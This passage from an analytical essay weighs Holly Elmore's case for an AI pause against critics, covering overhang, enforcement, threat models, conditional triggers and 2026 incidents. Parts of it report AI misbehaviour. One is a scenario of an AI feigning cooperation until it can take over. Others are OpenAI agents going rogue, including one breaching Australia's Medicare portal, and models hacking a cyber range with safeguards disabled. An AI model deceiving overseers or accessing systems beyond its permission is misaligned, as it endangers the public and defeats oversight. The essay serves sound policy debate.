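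The podcast's host raised another risk of waiting, that a century-long pause could leave people without AI when they needed it against a pandemic or climate change. Elmore replied that rushing to build AI in time would be much more dangerous than either. She doesn't think climate change could kill everyone, and she thinks nuclear war probably wouldn't. An engineered pandemic could, but she thinks AI is the most likely source of one. She would consider "a mad dash" only if something like an alien invasion were certain to kill everyone within a year.

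She also argued that there are many more ways to harm a system than to improve it, so a powerful new technology is likely to do harm by default. The host objected that most technologies have been good for people. Elmore answered that new technologies often do harm first and bring wider benefits once people adapt. Until now, she said, except in warfare, the early harm was never large enough to threaten human existence. Her claim therefore depends on how large the early harm from AI would be, which is what people disagree about.

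### Overhang

During a pause, chips, data and algorithms could keep improving while nobody trained larger models. Critics fear that this build-up, called an overhang, would make progress jump when the pause ended. Belrose pointed out that the computing power a given sum buys had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. She thinks a sudden jump is more dangerous than steady progress because researchers have less time to notice a problem in one system before a much stronger one arrives.

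Elmore thinks the overhang objection assumes that a pause changes nothing else. She told the Future of Life Institute podcast that data centres are the main buyers of advanced chips, and that manufacturers won't keep making as many for customers who can't use them. Engineers would take other jobs and investors would leave. She also cited work by AI Impacts that looked for overhangs in other technologies and found hardly any, though she admitted that relevant evidence is hard to get. She still accepts that if a pause begins just short of a dangerous model, slightly better algorithms could be enough for somebody to build it illegally, so she wants to stop while there is still a margin.

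Her answer is stronger for chips than for algorithms, which people can keep improving without a large data centre. She conceded in her 2023 post that an overhang could conceivably make a pause too dangerous, and mentioned raising the limit on computing power gradually, on a schedule, as one remedy. That would make any jump smaller, but it would also let companies train stronger models before anyone had shown them to be safe, which is what her pause is meant to prevent.

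The danger from an overhang depends on how the pause ends. If governments lift the pause only after developers have shown that it is safe to continue, they can require that evidence to cover the larger computers and better algorithms developed during the pause. The danger is greatest if the pause collapses because a government leaves the treaty or voters lose patience. Belrose expects the pause to end hastily or haphazardly, and Elmore's replies don't rule that out.

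### Enforcement and tyranny

Belrose also fears that, even if every country joined a pause, the global institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent worldwide tyranny more likely. She considers such a tyranny an existential catastrophe. If only some countries joined, she thinks they might be tempted to go to war with the others.

Elmore doesn't appear to have answered the point about tyranny directly. She came closest on the Future of Life Institute podcast, where she said that people might have to do "something uncomfortable" to save the world, and that giving up some kinds of computing would be better than dying. She called this a thought experiment, and expects that an early pause would make such measures unnecessary. Member states would enforce the treaty she has in mind, as they do the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. But she said AI would need much more monitoring than nuclear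 weapons, possibly including monitoring software as algorithms improve.

Inspecting a few dozen very large data centres wouldn't require a world government. But the danger Belrose describes grows with time, because inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. A long pause therefore carries more of this danger than a short one, and Elmore is willing to pause for a century.

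Belrose's comparison also omits the risk of tyranny from continuing AI development. Elmore told Shapira that some people at AI companies hope to win the race and bring in a new era on their own terms, which she called "a coup of everyone on Earth". If a company or government could take control that way, the tyranny could be permanent. Neither Elmore nor Belrose has estimated whether this risk is larger than the risk of tyranny from stopping.

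## How she answers demands for threat models and certainty

Before they will support a pause, some people who accept much of Elmore's case ask her to say exactly how AI would cause a catastrophe, to wait until the danger is certain or tests have revealed it, or to set out the policy in detail. She mostly refuses these demands, which would put part of the burden of proof back on critics of AI.

### Asking how it would happen

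Elmore told the Future of Life Institute podcast that it is hard to say which capabilities would mean doom, and that if people knew, "we'd kind of have the problem solved already". She prefers to state her goal, which is that nobody builds dangerous capabilities before people can mitigate the danger.

That explains why she can't name a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a catastrophe becomes possible, but not why she couldn't give a threat model. A person can describe how terrorists would use an AI system to make a virus without knowing which model will first be good enough to help them. She also overstates what a threshold would solve, because governments would know where to stop but not how to build anything safe beyond that point.

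Elmore does name threats when people press her. Besides biological attacks using jailbroken models, whose guardrails users have got past, she mentioned to Shapira worsening psychological effects on users, AI companies' growing influence inside systems such as the US military, and a future superintelligence that turns against people. These threats call for different responses. A pause on training might prevent the superintelligence, but it would not stop a terrorist from misusing a model already on sale.

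A better defence of her reluctance to rest everything on one scenario is that a detailed story is less likely than the general claim it illustrates, because every added step could fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance of happening. A sceptic could rightly call any one of them improbable, yet the chance that at least one happens is about 18%. But the routes may not be independent. If all 20 require AI far more capable than people, and nobody can build it, none of them can happen.

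In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport disputes that shared assumption. Responding to Anthropic employees who had said that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years, he denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. If he is right, the scenarios that involve superintelligence no longer apply, but the biological attack remains possible, because it needs only a model that knows enough biology and guardrails that fail.

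### General reasons to expect harm

Elmore offers general reasons to expect harm rather than a single scenario. Her main reason is that a system is easier to harm than to improve. She added on the podcast that defence takes longer than attack. For example, new ways of sending messages bring new scams, and people need time to recognise the wording, while companies such as Google need time to filter out the spam.

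Her main argument is sound for random changes. For example, most genetic mutations that affect an organism's survival are harmful. But companies train and test their models and keep the behaviour that customers like, so the changes they make aren't random. The argument applies mainly to whatever the companies' tests miss or their customers don't pay for, such as a model's hidden aims or harm to outsiders. That is a narrower worry, though it covers much of what Elmore fears.

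Elmore also argues from evolutionary biology that humans shouldn't assume they are safe, because most species go extinct, often through competition. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, which implies only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century. The danger rises when a more capable competitor arrives, as it did for the earlier human-like species that Alexander counted. But living competitors evolved to survive and reproduce, whereas developers train AI systems for other purposes. The comparison makes extinction by a rival easier to imagine, but Elmore still needs a reason to think that AI would become one.

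Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, raised another difficulty in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023). He shares her fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, but thinks most technology is good, including most AI so far. He worried that arguments that apply equally to the internet weaken the case against AGI. If campaigners give three reasons, he said, their opponents can answer the weakest and appear to win. Elmore wasn't sure this matters in a campaign, because there are many reasons to pause, from lost jobs to extinction.

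Miles's objection works well against the claim that change usually does harm, since that claim would have counted against electricity too. He offered a more specific reason to treat AGI differently. Ordinary technology helps people get more of what they want, and most people want basically good things, but AGI might pursue its own goals, which could be almost anything. This reason leaves out the steps that a full threat model would need, but it does distinguish AGI from the internet.

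Sceptics can also point to abstract predictions of disaster that failed, though others were right. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines on that scale never came. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued from theory that chemicals used in spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most of those sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, which formed through reactions that the 1974 theory had left out.

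So governments can be right to act on an incomplete threat model. But Molina and Rowland had named the chemicals and explained what they would do, so legislators knew what to ban. Elmore's general reasons give legislators much less guidance.

This matters because a safeguard against one AI disaster can make another more likely, as the blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) explains. For instance, governments could restrict the strongest models to trusted users, which would make misuse harder but concentrate power in fewer hands. Elmore's 2023 post suggests a way around this problem. She argues that a pause would address every kind of AI harm, or at least stop existing harms from getting worse. A pause would avoid the question of who may use the next system, since nobody would build it. But somebody would still have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to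 stop, and enforcing that decision would give governments more control, which Belrose fears.

### Waiting until the danger is clear

Like the critic of Elmore's 2023 post, Miles thought society could fix the faults of most AI systems after release, and that requiring companies to prove there were no problems first would delay solutions to many other problems. Elmore asked what would happen if a powerful AI's early mistakes were too big for anyone to correct. Miles largely agreed with her about AGI.

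Other people accept that a pause will be necessary but want it to begin at the brink of superintelligence, when researchers could study the models that most resemble it. Elmore's 2023 post gives three reasons against this:

- She doesn't see how anyone could know where the brink is.
- A pause needs a margin, because if the next step were superintelligence, a single violation could be disastrous.
- Winning a pause will take an unknown amount of time, so campaigners can't choose exactly when it starts.

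In June 2025, Elmore wrote in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that "to get a pause at any time you have to start asking now". She was answering a commenter who had quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's view that a pause would have much more impact later. If AI systems eventually make AI research ten times faster, stopping for one month at that point would hold back as much progress as stopping for ten months today. The commenter feared that society might get only one chance at a pause and waste it by acting early. Elmore called the idea of a single chance "asinine" because she expects a pause to become more popular as people get used to it.

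Neither of them had evidence about whether an early pause would use up public support. But faster research also strengthens Elmore's case for starting early. A test that gives a year's warning at today's pace would give about five weeks at ten times the pace, which is too little time for governments to negotiate a treaty. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic warned in June that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, and called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause.

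### A pause with a trigger

A conditional pause avoids some of these difficulties, because governments can pass the law before the danger appears. Another participant in the 2023 forum debate, an AI safety researcher, proposed that regulators make a developer stop once standard tests show that its model is too risky, with some room for error. One example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help. The developer would have to stop when the model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability, and could continue only after showing that the risk would not arise.

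This proposal also puts the burden of proof on developers, but only after a model reaches the trigger. Until then, development continues unless a test reveals danger. The researcher thought the later start would let safety researchers study stronger models, and that clearer evidence of danger might build support for a longer pause. Companies would accept the rule more easily because they wouldn't have to stop anything they were already doing. The researcher admitted that governments might still stop too late, but thought a cautious enough trigger would make that risk tiny.

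Elmore could campaign now for a law with a trigger, and legislators could pass it before any model reached that trigger, so her point about the time it takes to win a pause doesn't count against this version. Her doubt about the brink still applies, since the tests would have to measure the right ability and detect it in time. Even the researcher thought an unconditional pause would be easier to explain and harder for companies to game.

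Elmore also distrusts promises to stop later. She told Shapira that Anthropic had dropped and revised the if-then commitments in its responsible scaling policy, the company's rules for what it would do as its models became more dangerous. A legal trigger would be harder to change than a company's policy, so her example is a better argument against voluntary commitments than against a conditional pause written into law.

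She objects to evaluations for a related reason. Throughout her years of campaigning, she said, people have insisted that detailed knowledge of the models is important. But she thinks findings that are "not connected to any decisions" can be almost worse than nothing, because people assume somebody has the problem under control. She was criticising Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who analyses each major new model and, by Shapira's account, puts his P(doom) at about 70%. Elmore complained that he describes terrible findings and then keeps using the models enthusiastically. She wants people to practise stopping now, even if they could safely have gone a little further.

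The problem she describes is real, but a conditional pause is designed to solve it by requiring the developer to stop after a failed test. Elmore could still ask whether a government that had never stopped an AI company would enforce the rule the first time a developer failed.

### Warning shots and "Holly's basilisk"

Some people expect a warning shot, an AI disaster large enough to change policy and small enough to survive. In her post "Holly's basilisk", Elmore writes that the scariest thing about AI development is that people might not see the disaster coming. Her example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which an AI system appears cooperative until it is strong enough to take over. Such a system would have good reason to avoid a failed attempt that warned everyone.

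The title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who did not help build it. In Elmore's version, humans punish those who did help. She imagines that the danger becomes clear and a pause averts it. The public might then put people from AI companies on trial for a crime that no law had defined when they committed it, as the Allies did with Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. She told Shapira that she wasn't proposing a particular law and didn't want vigilante justice. She wanted people at the companies to consider this possibility and leave.

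Shapira thought retroactive punishment was wrong, and that campaigners should instead get a law passed and punish people who break it afterwards. The threat could also backfire, since employees who expect a pause to lead to their own trial have a reason to oppose the pause. Elmore partly allowed for this when she said prosecutors might offer leniency in exchange for help with safety.

The trials she describes could happen only if people discovered the danger and survived it, and she thinks there is a "very big chance" that everyone dies instead. Nobody knows how likely a survivable warning is, so waiting for one is a gamble. One might still come, and a campaigner who ruled it out would claim more than the evidence supports.

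### Leaving the details to legislators

When critics ask for the exact policy, Elmore answers that campaigners should state the goal and legislators should write the law. She said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that she would gladly share a perfect plan if she had one. She is open to restrictions on chips or algorithms, and would be interested in a law that made training data too expensive to use. But she wouldn't campaign for the data law, because it would hide her real reason for wanting to stop AI, which is that she believes it is dangerous.

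Miles found it hard to campaign with so little certainty. He thought a given policy had at least a 20% chance of making things worse, so shouting for it felt almost dishonest. Elmore replied that a short slogan gives up specificity but can still be correct. In her view, people who hear "Pause AI" learn that AI is dangerous and that there is a solution that doesn't involve building it. Miles came to agree that pausing was better than not pausing, but still wasn't convinced that campaigning for it would make the world better.

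A broad slogan can also leave its scope unclear, so people who agree with it could support different policies. In the dialogue with Miles, Elmore heard the objection that people might take "Pause AI" to include narrow systems that could save lives. She replied that she did mean a pause on development and deployment, but qualified this with "I think". A few months later, she told the podcast that narrow AI was not the target unless it posed grave risks.

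Voters can judge whether they want the goal, but they can't tell whether a treaty would achieve it without knowing the details. A pause could reduce or increase risk overall, depending on which countries join, what they must stop doing and how inspectors catch violations.

Details matter in much smaller laws too. In 2026 Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers' access in a crisis. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, supported the requirement but noted that the maximum fine was only about $20 million a day, which he thought a company could easily afford if the alternative was to stop serving its model. Elmore says such detailed analysis is useless unless it informs a decision, and here it could help legislators write a better law.

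Elmore's division of labour made more sense when she spent most of her time protesting. She now talks directly to elected representatives, who have to vote on a text. On the Effective Altruism Forum, she wrote that "you pause FIRST" and sort out the technical details afterwards. Governments could settle some questions later, including exactly what would end the pause, but they can't enforce a pause until they define what has to stop.

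### The incidents of 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

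The Medicare breach is an example for people who ask how an AI system could do damage that its developer never intended. But it came nowhere near causing extinction. To threaten everyone, an agent would have to keep operating after people discovered it, obtain the means to kill on a vast scale and defeat attempts to stop it. The breach illustrates only the beginning of such a threat model. It also shows a problem with waiting for warning shots, because a government can't respond to a warning that reaches it three months late.

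In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. However, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result makes a serious cyberattack much easier to imagine, but it doesn't establish that the models could defeat a well-defended company, let alone kill everyone.

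The test also helps show when a pause should begin. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on this network, so a regulator watching only for successful break-ins would have seen OpenAI's models go from no break-ins to a break-in in every completed run. That supports Elmore's demand for a margin. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network in April. A conditional pause triggered by that result would have begun well before the institute reported on the two Astra models in December. The institute can publish results like these, but it is not a regulator and can't order a company to stop.
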